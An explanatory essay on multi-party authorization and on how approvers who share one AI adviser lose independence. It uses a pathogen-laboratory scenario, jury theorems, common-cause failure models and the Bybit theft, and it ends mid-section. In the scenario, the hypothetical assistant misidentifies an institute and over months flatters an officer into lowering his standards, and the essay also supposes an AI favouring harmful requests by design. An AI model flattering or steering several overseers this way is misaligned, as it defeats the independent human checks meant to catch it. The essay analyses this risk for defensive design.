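# Multi-party authorization when every approver consults the same AI

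## How multi-party authorization works and what it assumes

Multi-party authorization is a safeguard that requires several people to approve an action before it goes ahead. Banks use it for vaults and large cheques, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and software companies for changes that could delete customers' data. AI developers use it too. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, an announcement from May 2025, lists two-party authorization among more than 100 security controls that protect the company's model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI model.

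Multi-party authorization requires several people to approve a request. One person may make a mistake, believe a lie or take a bribe, but several are unlikely to do so over the same request if their failures are independent. If they all take advice from the same AI system, a single error in that system can affect all of them, and their signatures will look the same as if they had not shared a source of advice.

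Suppose a national laboratory stores a dangerous pathogen and sometimes sends samples to other institutes. A sample leaves the building only if the scientific director, the biosafety officer and the security officer all consent. This is a k-of-n rule, under which an action goes ahead only if at least k of n named people, called approvers, consent. The laboratory's rule is 3-of-3. If it named five officers and accepted the consent of any three, the rule would be 3-of-5. Real laboratories often have laxer rules. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that a national advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a federal two-person mandate in 2011 and left the choice to each laboratory.

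### Related rules and where they come from

The classic statement of the idea is the principle of separation of privilege, one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Once the lock is shut, its owner can keep the keys apart and make different people or organisations responsible for them, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's two examples from outside computing are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

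Going from two keys to k of n is awkward with ordinary locks. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 padlocks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative is to split a secret number, such as the combination of a safe, into n pieces so that any k pieces recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. For k = 3 the method uses a parabola:

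q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

The secret is a₀ in the equation of a parabola, y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x². Whoever sets up the scheme picks a₁ and a₂ at random and gives each officer one point on the curve. Three points fix a parabola, so any three officers can work out a₀ together. Two points are compatible with every possible value of a₀, so two officers know no more about the secret than an outsider. This is exactly true in the full scheme, which does its arithmetic modulo a prime number. Shamir applies the scheme to a company that requires three signatures on each cheque, where a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a cheque.

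However, the number of pieces is only a proxy for the number of people. Shamir points out that a company could give its president three pieces, and the president could then sign alone. Even when three people hold one piece each, the mathematics doesn't show whether they thought separately about the cheque.

Terms in this area are used loosely. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes dual authorization as a mechanism that executes a command only after two authorized individuals approve it, and gives "two-person control" as another name for it. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control*, which comes from a defence document, is more demanding. It requires at least two authorized people to keep material under continuous surveillance, each of them capable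 of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure.

In the laboratory, the stricter form of the two-person rule requires two technicians to enter the freezer room together and watch each other take the vial. The second technician has to understand the work. Pedersen notes that US Air Force instructions for nuclear weapons require everyone in a "no-lone zone" to be able to spot a wrong procedure, a requirement missing from a navy-sponsored report of 1979. Under dual authorization, two officers approve the release before anyone opens the freezer, and they may sit in different buildings and never see the vial. Separation of duties divides the work itself, so the officer who approves shipments does not also keep the inventory. That officer might approve a bad shipment alone but would struggle to hide it without help. NIST similarly wants the staff who administer access controls to have no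 part in administering the audits.

The three officers are using dual authorization with a third signature added. They judge requests, mostly on paper, and that judgement is the part of the arrangement an AI adviser can influence.

### What the rules guard against

A k-of-n rule guards against a single approver making a mistake, having a credential stolen, being bribed or coerced, or being deceived. It guards against some of these better than others.

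Mistakes are the most common problem that multi-party authorization guards against. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on practice at Google, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues put preventing mistakes and unintentional policy violations first among the benefits of involving a second person. They ask how many of the commands engineers type by hand are one typo away from an outage.

Stolen credentials matter most in computing. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, documentation from a cloud data company, describes a ransomware attacker who takes over one administrator's account and deactivates the customer's encryption keys, which makes the data unreadable. Requiring multi-party approval means the attacker has to take over several accounts, which is harder. Thieves have managed the physical equivalent. In 1855 a gang stole gold that was being shipped from London to Paris in safes with two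 different locks, even though the railway company had kept the keys apart during the first leg. According to Pedersen, a railway insider supplied a wax impression of one key, and the ringleader made an impression of the other, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

On bribery, the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government guideline, states an assumption that most such documents leave unsaid: malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. Coercion is different because it requires no agreement between the victims. In December 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland seized the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, who both held keys to the vault. Fearing for their families, the two men worked a normal day and then let the robbers in after closing time. The gang left with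 £26.5 million. Having two keyholders gave little protection because the gang had made the same threat to both.

Deception works in a similar way. A forged letter from the receiving institute might fool one of the laboratory's officers. The second and third signatures add a good deal of protection if the forger has to tell each officer a different lie, or if each officer checks with the institute through a different channel. But if all three read the same letter in the file, one lie may fool them all.

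An AI adviser affects what officers believe about a request. It normally holds none of their credentials, and it does not affect whether a gang can find their homes. Shared AI advice therefore mainly affects the risk that officers will be mistaken or deceived, which are also the threats that an honest, well-guarded officer has the least warning of.

### The calculation

An approver can err by approving a request they should have refused (a wrongful approval) or by refusing a sound one (a wrongful refusal). Let p be the probability that one approver wrongly approves a harmful request.

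The value of p depends on the circumstances as well as the person. Barrett and colleagues observe that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorizing when the request is narrow. They also observe that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager standing over the desk. An approver who can never say no has p = 1. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to make sure that people can say no before building such a system.

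Take p = 0.1 for every officer, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. With two officers who must both consent, a harmful request gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three who must all consent, the figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. For any k and n, if the officers err independently, the binomial formula gives

P(at least k of n approve) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

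where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers out of n. For 3-of-5 the sum has three terms. There are ten ways for exactly three officers to err, which contribute 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081. Exactly four errors contribute 5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00045, and five contribute 0.00001. The total is 0.00856.

Requiring more approvals from the same group makes wrongful refusals more likely. If each officer also has a 0.1 chance of refusing a sound request, the same formula gives the probabilities in the right-hand column below.

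| Rule | Harmful request goes through | Sound request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00856 | 0.00856 |

The 3-of-3 rule requires unanimity, so it blocks more than a quarter of the sound requests. Shamir notes that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and for guarding cryptographic keys he suggests n = 2k − 1, a pattern that 3-of-5 fits. Requiring several approvals also causes delay, and NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public safety may need an immediate response. The laboratory accepts these drawbacks because a wrongful approval could be catastrophic, and in return it expects to let through one harmful request in a thousand.

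That expectation comes from the multiplication. Written out in full, the probability that all three officers approve a harmful request is

P(first approves) × P(second approves, given that the first did) × P(third approves, given that both did)

Using 0.1 for all three factors assumes that the second and third officers are no more likely to err once the first has erred, which is roughly what independence means here. The officers' individual records can't justify this assumption, since three people with excellent records may still err on the same day for the same reason. If they always err together, the second and third factors are 1 and the laboratory's figure is back to 0.1. The 3-of-5 figure depends on the same assumption, and its largest term applies it to each of the ten possible groups of three officers.

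### Where the AI comes in

Suppose the laboratory receives a request from an institute that has a bad safety record and a name very similar to that of a reputable institute. All three officers have some contact with the same AI assistant, which confuses the two institutes.

The security officer pastes the request into the assistant and asks whether the institute holds a valid licence for this pathogen, and the assistant answers that it does. Advice like this is the most visible kind of influence, and the chat log will probably still exist if anyone investigates.

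The scientific director never uses the assistant himself, but it writes the one-page briefing his office sends him on each request. This briefing describes the clean inspection record of the wrong institute. The director may not know that an AI wrote it, and he has no particular reason to doubt its accuracy.

The biosafety officer has not mentioned the request to the assistant either. But for months he has told it about colleagues who call him an obstacle, and it has repeatedly replied that his standards are stricter than they need to be. When the form arrives, he signs it more readily than he would have a year earlier. His threshold for approval has changed even though he has adopted no false beliefs about the institute, and nothing in the file on this shipment explains the change.

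The assistant in this story is a shared adviser, meaning an AI system that more than one approver consults, confides in or reads briefings from before deciding. Banning AI from the approval meeting would not have removed it, because none of the three approvers used it there.

The officers could also have had this problem if they had used different products. Two assistants, even from different companies, can belong to the same model lineage, which is a family of AI models that share a base model or training data, or that developers have trained on one another's outputs. Assistants in the same lineage may make some of the same errors.

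Alongside separation of privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder list the principle of least common mechanism, under which designers should minimize any mechanism that all users share and depend on. They recommend a library procedure that users can replace over a supervisor procedure that everyone has to rely on, so that a user who distrusts the standard version can substitute another and avoid harm from a mistake in it. They were writing about program code, so applying the principle to an AI's advice is an analogy, but a fairly close one.

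Barrett and colleagues report that multi-party authorization in large organizations often has "one key weakness": all the parties work on the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several or even all of them. Their remedy keeps the same number of approvers but, for very risky operations, requires the requester to confirm on a separate, hardened mobile device as well. An attacker who controls every workstation would still lack that confirmation. They add that the second device alone does not protect against a dishonest insider, so a second person is still needed.

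## What independence between approvers means

The laboratory's figure of one harmful request in a thousand holds only if the officers' errors are independent in a particular sense. Testing for this independence by measuring how often the officers vote alike gives the wrong answer.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and each officer wrongly approves 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the sound ones. The officers never talk to each other and have no adviser in common. Any two officers both approve 41% of all requests (40.5% are sound and 0.5% are harmful). Each officer approves half of all requests, so this figure would be 25% if their votes were unrelated. One officer's approval raises the probability that a second will approve the same request from 50% to 82%, because both are good at recognising sound requests.

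Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the same effect among jurors in *Independent Opinions?* (2013). A competent juror's vote to convict is evidence that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that another competent juror will vote to convict too. To get officers whose votes did not correlate, the laboratory would have to appoint at least one who could not tell sound requests from harmful ones.

A useful test holds the merits of the request fixed. Two officers have conditional independence if, given the merits of the request, learning that one of them erred tells you nothing about whether the other did. For harmful requests this means

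P(both approve | harmful) = P(first approves | harmful) × P(second approves | harmful)

where the vertical bar stands for "given that the request is". A matching equation has to hold for sound requests. The officers in the example pass the test, since any two of them both approve 1% of harmful requests, which is 0.1 × 0.1.

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem relies on the same assumption. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the reliability of a majority rises toward certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the idea of an infallible crowd untenable, because shared evidence and circumstances will sometimes mislead all the voters together.

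### One adviser, several approvers

A laboratory sees few harmful requests, so it can't easily measure whether its officers' wrongful approvals cluster, but it can still ask what causes them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle for this in *The Direction of Time* (1956). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains it, if two events happen together more often than chance would predict and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once you know whether that cause was present.

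Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, or on 17% of nights overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%.

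The same figures can describe the laboratory. Suppose the assistant favours one harmful request in ten. An officer approves a harmful request with probability 0.8 if the assistant favours it and 0.1 if it doesn't. The 0.8 is the follow rate, the probability that an approver approves a harmful request when the shared assistant favours it. Each officer approves 17% of harmful requests overall. If three such officers erred independently, they would together let through about 0.5%. Because these three consult the same assistant, they let through 5.2%, roughly ten times as many, though nobody could tell the two groups apart from the officers' individual records. Reliability engineers describe this kind of dependence with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once.

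In a causal diagram of the laboratory without an assistant, an arrow runs from the merits of the request to each officer's decision. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that conditional independence holds in such a diagram, as long as the merits are the only common cause and no officer's opinion affects another's. The assistant adds a second point, with an arrow to each officer's decision. An arrow also runs from the merits to the assistant, because its advice is usually better than a guess, but when the advice is wrong, the same error reaches all three officers.

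The second common cause can be unrelated to the evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who think better of a defendant when the sun is shining. Even if you already know the truth about the defendant, one lenient vote suggests good weather, which makes other lenient votes more likely. The assistant gave the security officer false evidence when it said that the institute had a valid licence. The biosafety officer had heard for months that his standards were too strict, which, like the sunshine, could make him more lenient without giving him any evidence about the case.

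The calculation for a k-of-n rule needs the officers to be independent given the merits of the request alone. In the example, they are independent once you also know what the assistant advised: when it favours a harmful request, two officers both approve with probability 0.8 × 0.8. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard independence given all the common causes as the easiest kind to defend. However, it doesn't help the laboratory, which can't know on a given day whether the advice is good. The laboratory's risk is an average over the assistant's good and bad answers, and the bad answers account for nearly all of the cases in which three officers err together.

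A common influence does not always destroy that independence. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, points out that two voters who always follow an infallible leader remain independent in the technical sense, because each is certain to be right whatever the other does. If the leader is right only 70% of the time, two voters who always follow are not independent, because when one is right, the other is certain to be. Estlund also constructs an intermediate case in which the leader is right 80% of the time, each voter agrees with the leader 60% of the time, and each voter is right 60% of the time whether or not the other is. The voters remain independent because their errors rarely coincide when the leader is right, which exactly offsets their tendency to be right or wrong together when the leader is wrong. Deference and independence are therefore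 compatible, but there is no obvious reason to expect such an exact offset among officers who consult the same assistant.

Estlund's more practical point is that deferring to someone better informed can make each voter more accurate. A good AI adviser can do the same for each approver. Suppose three officers must all approve a request, and each wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests, independently of the others. Together they let through 0.1%. If they all start following an assistant that favours only 1% of harmful requests, each officer becomes ten times less likely to approve one, but the three together now let through 1%, ten times as many as before. An organisation that measures only individual performance would record this as an improvement.

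### Collusion, discussion and public evidence

Approvers can err together without a shared adviser, and the remedies are different.

In collusion, two or more officers agree to approve something they know they should refuse. Their decisions are linked by a plan, and an investigator can look for meetings, messages or payments. Officers who share an adviser may be strangers acting in good faith. The Missouri guideline's assumption that collusion is much rarer than individual misconduct may well be right, but it doesn't address how often honest people receive the same bad advice.

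Officers can also sway one another in a meeting. If the scientific director speaks first and the others give way, his opinion is a cause of theirs. The usual remedy is to collect decisions separately and in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems warns against concluding that secret votes are independent, since secrecy does not remove causes that the voters share. Separating the three officers would stop the director from dominating the others, but all three could still ask the assistant.

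Approvers who decide separately lose the chance to learn from each other. The entry describes deliberation as a sharing of sources, in which one person's knowledge comes to inform everyone's judgement. If the biosafety officer has telephoned the receiving institute, a meeting lets the other two hear what he learned. The entry adds that groups whose members already have the same information gain little from deliberating. Three officers who have all read the assistant's view would mostly tell each other what they already know, and might take their agreement as confirmation.

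Public evidence is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a shared adviser. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Every juror sees the hair and may be misled by it. In another example, if you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. The votes are therefore not independent given the truth, but they are independent given the evidence, because each juror interprets it separately. Dietrich and List show that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, because adding jurors corrects mistakes of interpretation but can't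 correct the evidence.

Three officers who read the same file are in much the same position as those jurors. If the file is misleading, they may all go wrong, but if one of them misreads the licence, the other two may still read it correctly. When all three ask the assistant what the file means, they lose that protection, because they share any misreading it gives them. This loss is also harder to see, because everyone knows that the officers read the same file, but a private conversation with an assistant may leave no trace in it.

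### Separate people with the same information

Approvers can be independent in several ways. They may be different people with separate credentials, and their incentives may differ enough that no single manager can pressure them all. These separations don't show that the approvers have independent information, meaning that each learns about the request by a route that could fail without the other routes failing.

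Dividing the checks between approvers can stop more harmful requests than independence does. Suppose every harmful request has exactly one defect, which is equally likely to be a false licence or unsafe packaging. The security officer checks only licences and the biosafety officer checks only packaging, both without error. Each approves half of all harmful requests. Two independent officers with that record would both approve a quarter of harmful requests, but these two never approve the same one. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a similar structure, in which two agents each watch one of two suspects, who will meet only if both leave home at noon. If the suspects don't meet and one of them went out, the other must have stayed in. The laboratory loses this advantage if both officers give the whole file to one assistant and accept its overall verdict.

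### The Bybit theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record shows that requiring separate people to sign with separate keys can add little protection when they all rely on the same source of information. The exchange Bybit kept a large amount of ether, a digital currency, in a wallet meant for secure offline storage. Transfers out required at least three signatures. On 21 February 2025 the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit account. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, Zhou followed a link and approved the transfer. Half an hour later the chief financial officer called to tell him all the ether was gone.

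*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion. The three executives had actually signed an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI linked the thieves to North Korea. They had earlier broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to collect the signatures. From there they changed what Bybit's signers saw on screen, while Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual.

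Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Zhou as saying afterwards that all the signers saw the altered page and that it showed the correct address. Each signer also had to confirm on a separate device. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered requests would have looked at that stage and found them easy to confuse, because the important part was data that people can't read. They conclude that the signers trusted the web page and did not carefully check what they were signing.

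The separate keys still protected Bybit from a thief who had stolen one or two of them. These thieves did not need to steal any, because three honest executives signed for them. Any additional signers would have looked at the same page.

On the day of the theft, *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, stated that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. If so, they would have had to defeat Bybit's safeguards several times. Investigators from the firm Sygnia later found that the attack had not come through Bybit's own systems, as CTech reported, and traced it to the developer's machine at Safe. A second Trail of Bits article, *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, notes that all the signers used the same signing page, and that compromising that one page defeated the purpose of requiring several signatures.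 It also suggests, as an outsider's inference, that the signers had no second way to confirm what the page showed.

This is structurally similar to a shared AI adviser because in both cases a single fault reaches every approver, and each then gives a valid signature in good faith.

But Bybit's signers saw a false display, which left them mistaken about which action they were approving. An officer persuaded by an AI knows which institute the pathogen is going to, and is mistaken about whether it should go there. An officer can also resist persuasion if the assistant's reasoning seems weak or contradicts something they remember, whereas nothing on Bybit's page gave the signers a reason to object. That is why the follow rate at Bybit was close to 1, and the case provides no evidence about how often people follow advice.

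Correcting the error is also different. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* lists measures that might have stopped the theft, including a preview of where the money would really go. That preview would have exposed the error immediately because a payment's destination is a fact, but no preview can show approvers whether a shipment is wise.

Some uses of AI fall between the two. The scientific director saw only the assistant's briefing, not the underlying documents, so for him the assistant worked much like Bybit's signing page. An assistant that summarises the request is partly a display, and it becomes more like one as its readers look at less of the original.

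### Hard cases

In doubtful cases, you can apply the definition by imagining a request you know is harmful. If learning that one officer had approved it would make you think another officer was more likely to have approved it too, the two are not independent.

Suppose two officers consult the same model, and neither can see the other's conversation. This privacy prevents them from influencing each other, but if the model confuses the two institutes in one conversation, it will probably do so in the other. The errors may not match perfectly, because the officers may ask different questions and a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. So the answer to the test question is yes, to a degree that depends on how consistently the model repeats its mistakes.

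Two products built on one model may be less independent than they look, since a different brand name or tone of voice does not make them independent. Errors that come from the underlying model will tend to appear in both. But if one product looks up licences in an official register and the other relies on what the model learned in training, the first may catch an error that the second makes.

The independence of models from two vendors is harder to judge from the outside. They may share a lineage, and even if they don't, both may rely on the same inaccurate web page, which would then be a common cause further up the diagram. The correlation between their errors has to be measured.

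One approver who uses no AI can restore much of the protection. In the earlier example, any two officers who consult the assistant both approve 7.3% of harmful requests. If the third officer works entirely separately and wrongly approves 10%, all three approve about 0.7%, compared with 5.2% when all three consult it. For this to work, the rule must require the separate officer's consent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three of the four colleagues who use the assistant could approve the request without that officer. The officer must also not receive AI advice secondhand. The scientific director did, although he never opened the assistant himself.

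The most troublesome case is an AI that also drafted the request. Suppose the receiving institute used the assistant to write its safety plan, and the assistant left out a step because it wrongly believed the step was unnecessary. If the officers then ask the same assistant whether the plan is adequate, the false belief that made the request harmful also makes it look sound. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a similar case, a murder trial in which the defendant's purchase of cyanide made the murder easier to commit and also persuades the jurors that it took place. In the trial, the common cause leads the jurors towards the truth, but in the laboratory it misleads the officers. The earlier example assumed that the assistant favours one harmful request in ten. The share could be much higher among harmful requests that it drafted itself, because they contain the mistakes it is least able to recognise.

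### The argument in five premises

The concern about shared advisers can now be put as an argument.

1. The approvers draw on one AI system, or on systems from one model lineage.
2. That system can favour a harmful request, whether through error, through someone else's deception or by design.
3. Approvers often follow it when it does.
4. It pushes them all in the same direction in the same decision.
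5. No approver whose consent the rule requires gets decisive information from elsewhere.

Therefore, k approvals protect against such a request little better than one.

The strength of the conclusion depends a good deal on how often officers follow the assistant. With a follow rate of 0.8, one officer in the earlier example lets through 17% of harmful requests and three let through 5.2%. Requiring three signatures is then about three times as safe as requiring one. That is a useful gain, but three independent officers with the same individual records would be about 35 times as safe as one. If the officers always followed the assistant when it favoured a harmful request, one would let through 19% and three would let through 10%. Adding more officers could never bring the figure below 10%, because the assistant favours that share of harmful requests. The argument is therefore strongest where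 approvers rarely overrule the AI, and how often they do so is an empirical question.

The premise about direction could also be false. An assistant that agreed with whoever was asking would encourage a trusting officer to approve and a doubtful one to refuse. Under a rule that requires unanimity, the doubtful officer's refusal would still stop the shipment. The argument holds only if the assistant favours the request itself or lowers everyone's standards at once.

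An organisation can do the most about the last premise. If the biosafety officer calls the reputable institute on a number he found himself, he may learn that it never asked for a sample. If the rule requires his consent, the vial then stays in the freezer even if the other two approvers are wrong.

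## Common-cause failure in machines, software and human checking

Nuclear engineers have worked on shared failures for half a century. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so designers install several cooling pumps where one would be enough. If each pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, three pumps will all fail together only once in a million attempts.

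Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), known to engineers as NUREG/CR-4780, reports that dependent failures have been major contributors to reactor incidents and accidents. This is partly because spare equipment had made accidents from coincidental failures so rare that failures with a shared cause accounted for much of the remaining risk.

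### Root causes and coupling factors

Engineers explain a common-cause failure by asking why one component failed and why the others failed with it. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, call the first reason the root cause and the second the coupling factor, a property that makes several items susceptible to the same root cause. If two devices fail because their room becomes humid, the humidity is the root cause and their shared location is the coupling factor.

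At one American plant, a backup system for cooling the reactor failed to start even though it had duplicate pumps and valves. The designers had chosen motors that were too small to open the valves against the pressure the pumps created. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick identify this design error as the root cause. The valves failed together because they were identical and used under identical conditions. Routine tests had not revealed the problem before the plant needed the system.

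Rausand treats the search for coupling factors as a search for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. In the laboratory, the root cause is that the assistant confused two institutes, and the coupling factor is that all three officers rely on the assistant. The laboratory can reduce the risk either by getting a more accurate assistant or by having fewer officers rely on it.

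Failures with a common cause can happen at different times. Rausand describes gas detectors in a humid room that break down one by one, perhaps a long time apart. The biosafety officer's standards slipped in a similar way, over months of conversations.

Engineers use better components to resist more root causes, and put pumps in separate rooms to weaken the coupling. Staggering maintenance can also help. If technicians service three pumps a month apart and test each one before servicing the next, they will probably find a mistake on the first pump before anyone repeats it on the third.

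Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick also allow analysts to dismiss some scenarios in which different people would have to make the same mistake on each component. People vary in how they interpret instructions and how tired or stressed they are, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. That reasoning is weaker if they all ask the same AI assistant what the instructions mean.

### The beta factor

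The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment, sometimes estimated the probability of a joint failure with a rough compromise called the square root method. Analysts calculated the probability once assuming the components were independent and once assuming they always failed together, then took the geometric mean. For two officers who each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests, the two probabilities are 1% and 10%, and their geometric mean is 3.2%. The method gives the same estimate however much or little the officers have in common.

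In the same year Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a model that could draw on failure records. It divides a component's failure probability p into two parts:

independent failures = (1 − β) × p

common-cause failures = β × p

Here β is the beta factor. If β is 0.1, one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables the whole group. For three officers with p = 0.1, each wrongly approves 9% of harmful requests for separate reasons, and all three approve another 1% together. The probability that all three approve is about 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.07%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% for independent officers, and adding officers could never bring it below 1%.

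Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick estimated beta factors from 3,000 reports of actual or potential failures at American reactors. Some of their results appear below.

| Component | Reports | Actual common-cause events | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps | 255 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Diesel generators | 674 | 13 | 0.05 |
| Motor-operated valves | 947 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Safety injection pumps | 112 | 6 | 0.17 |
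| Reactor trip breakers | 72 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Relief valves, boiling water reactors | 172 | 7 | 0.22 |
| All 13 component types | 3,000 | 78 | 0.10 (average) |

Beta factors became popular because they vary much less between component types than failure rates do. Engineers can also estimate a beta factor from a record of failures alone, whereas a failure rate requires a count of the times the component worked.

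The values are still uncertain. Common-cause events are so rare that no plant has enough of its own, so analysts have to judge which events at other plants could have happened at theirs. In a European exercise in the mid-1980s, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency water system at a German reactor. Once the teams interpreted the data consistently, the choice between established models made little difference, and the largest uncertainties came from collecting and interpreting the data. The figures in the table are also probably too high, because plants did not report all their single failures. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick recommend using the figures only for a first, coarse screening.

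Where records are missing, engineers sometimes use a checklist to estimate the beta factor. Rausand describes one from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, with about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The score gives a beta factor between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors.

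A beta factor is a share of failures, so it can mislead when the total changes. In an earlier example, three independent officers all began to follow a more accurate assistant. Their beta factor rose from 0 to 1, but their joint error rate rose only tenfold because each officer erred less often.

### When only part of the group fails

In Fleming's model, a shared cause disables either every component or none. Real causes often disable only some. This matters for any k-of-n rule that doesn't require unanimity, since an assistant can defeat a 3-of-5 rule by misleading three of the five officers.

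The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. For three officers, β becomes the probability that the cause of one officer's error also affects at least one of the others. A second parameter, γ, is the probability that a cause affecting two officers affects the third as well. The probabilities are then

one particular officer errs for separate reasons: (1 − β) × p

two particular officers err from a shared cause that spares the third: ½ × β × (1 − γ) × p

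all three err from a shared cause: β × γ × p

With p = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, these come to 8%, 0.5% and 1%. Under a 3-of-3 rule, about 1.2% of harmful requests would go through, compared with 2.1% in Fleming's model with the same β. Under a 2-of-3 rule, about 4.4% would, compared with 3.9%. Fleming's model therefore overestimates the risk under the 3-of-3 rule here and underestimates it under the 2-of-3 rule.

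The alpha factor model instead uses as its parameters the fractions of all failure events that involve one component, two components, three components and so on. Analysts can estimate these fractions more directly from incident reports, because the reports already describe events.

A third alternative, the binomial failure rate model, comes closest to the laboratory's situation. It assumes that shocks occasionally strike the whole system and that each component has its own chance of surviving them. In the earlier example, the assistant recommended approving 10% of harmful requests, and each officer followed that advice with probability 0.8. The bad advice is the shock, and 0.8 is each officer's chance of failing when it strikes. About 47% of each officer's wrongful approvals came from following the assistant. Fleming's model with a beta factor of 0.47 would predict that all three officers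 approve 8.1% of harmful requests, but the true figure is 5.2% because sometimes at least one officer rejects the bad advice.

The first version of the binomial model included only shocks that components could survive, and it underestimated how often large groups failed together. A later version adds "lethal shocks", which disable every component. The altered signing page at Bybit was close to a lethal shock. An estimate of the laboratory's risk based on an average follow rate could also underestimate how often all the officers fail together, because a few wrong answers may be convincing enough to persuade every officer.

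### Programs written separately

Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running three copies gives no protection against a design error. One proposed remedy was N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and a computer acts on the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

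Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the shared failures occurred because programmers had taken the shortcut of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds its numbers.

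Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs,

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(two programs both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

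where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The first term on the last line is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Officers who never use an AI can also make the same mistakes together. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are fairly easy to recognise, and each officer approves 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each officer approves 55% of those. Each officer still approves 10% of harmful requests overall, but about 1.7% of harmful requests get approval from all three, 17 times the laboratory's original figure of one in a thousand. The difficulty of the request acts as a common cause, much as the assistant's advice did. The original figure was therefore probably too low even before the officers began using an assistant.

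Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If θA and θB are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

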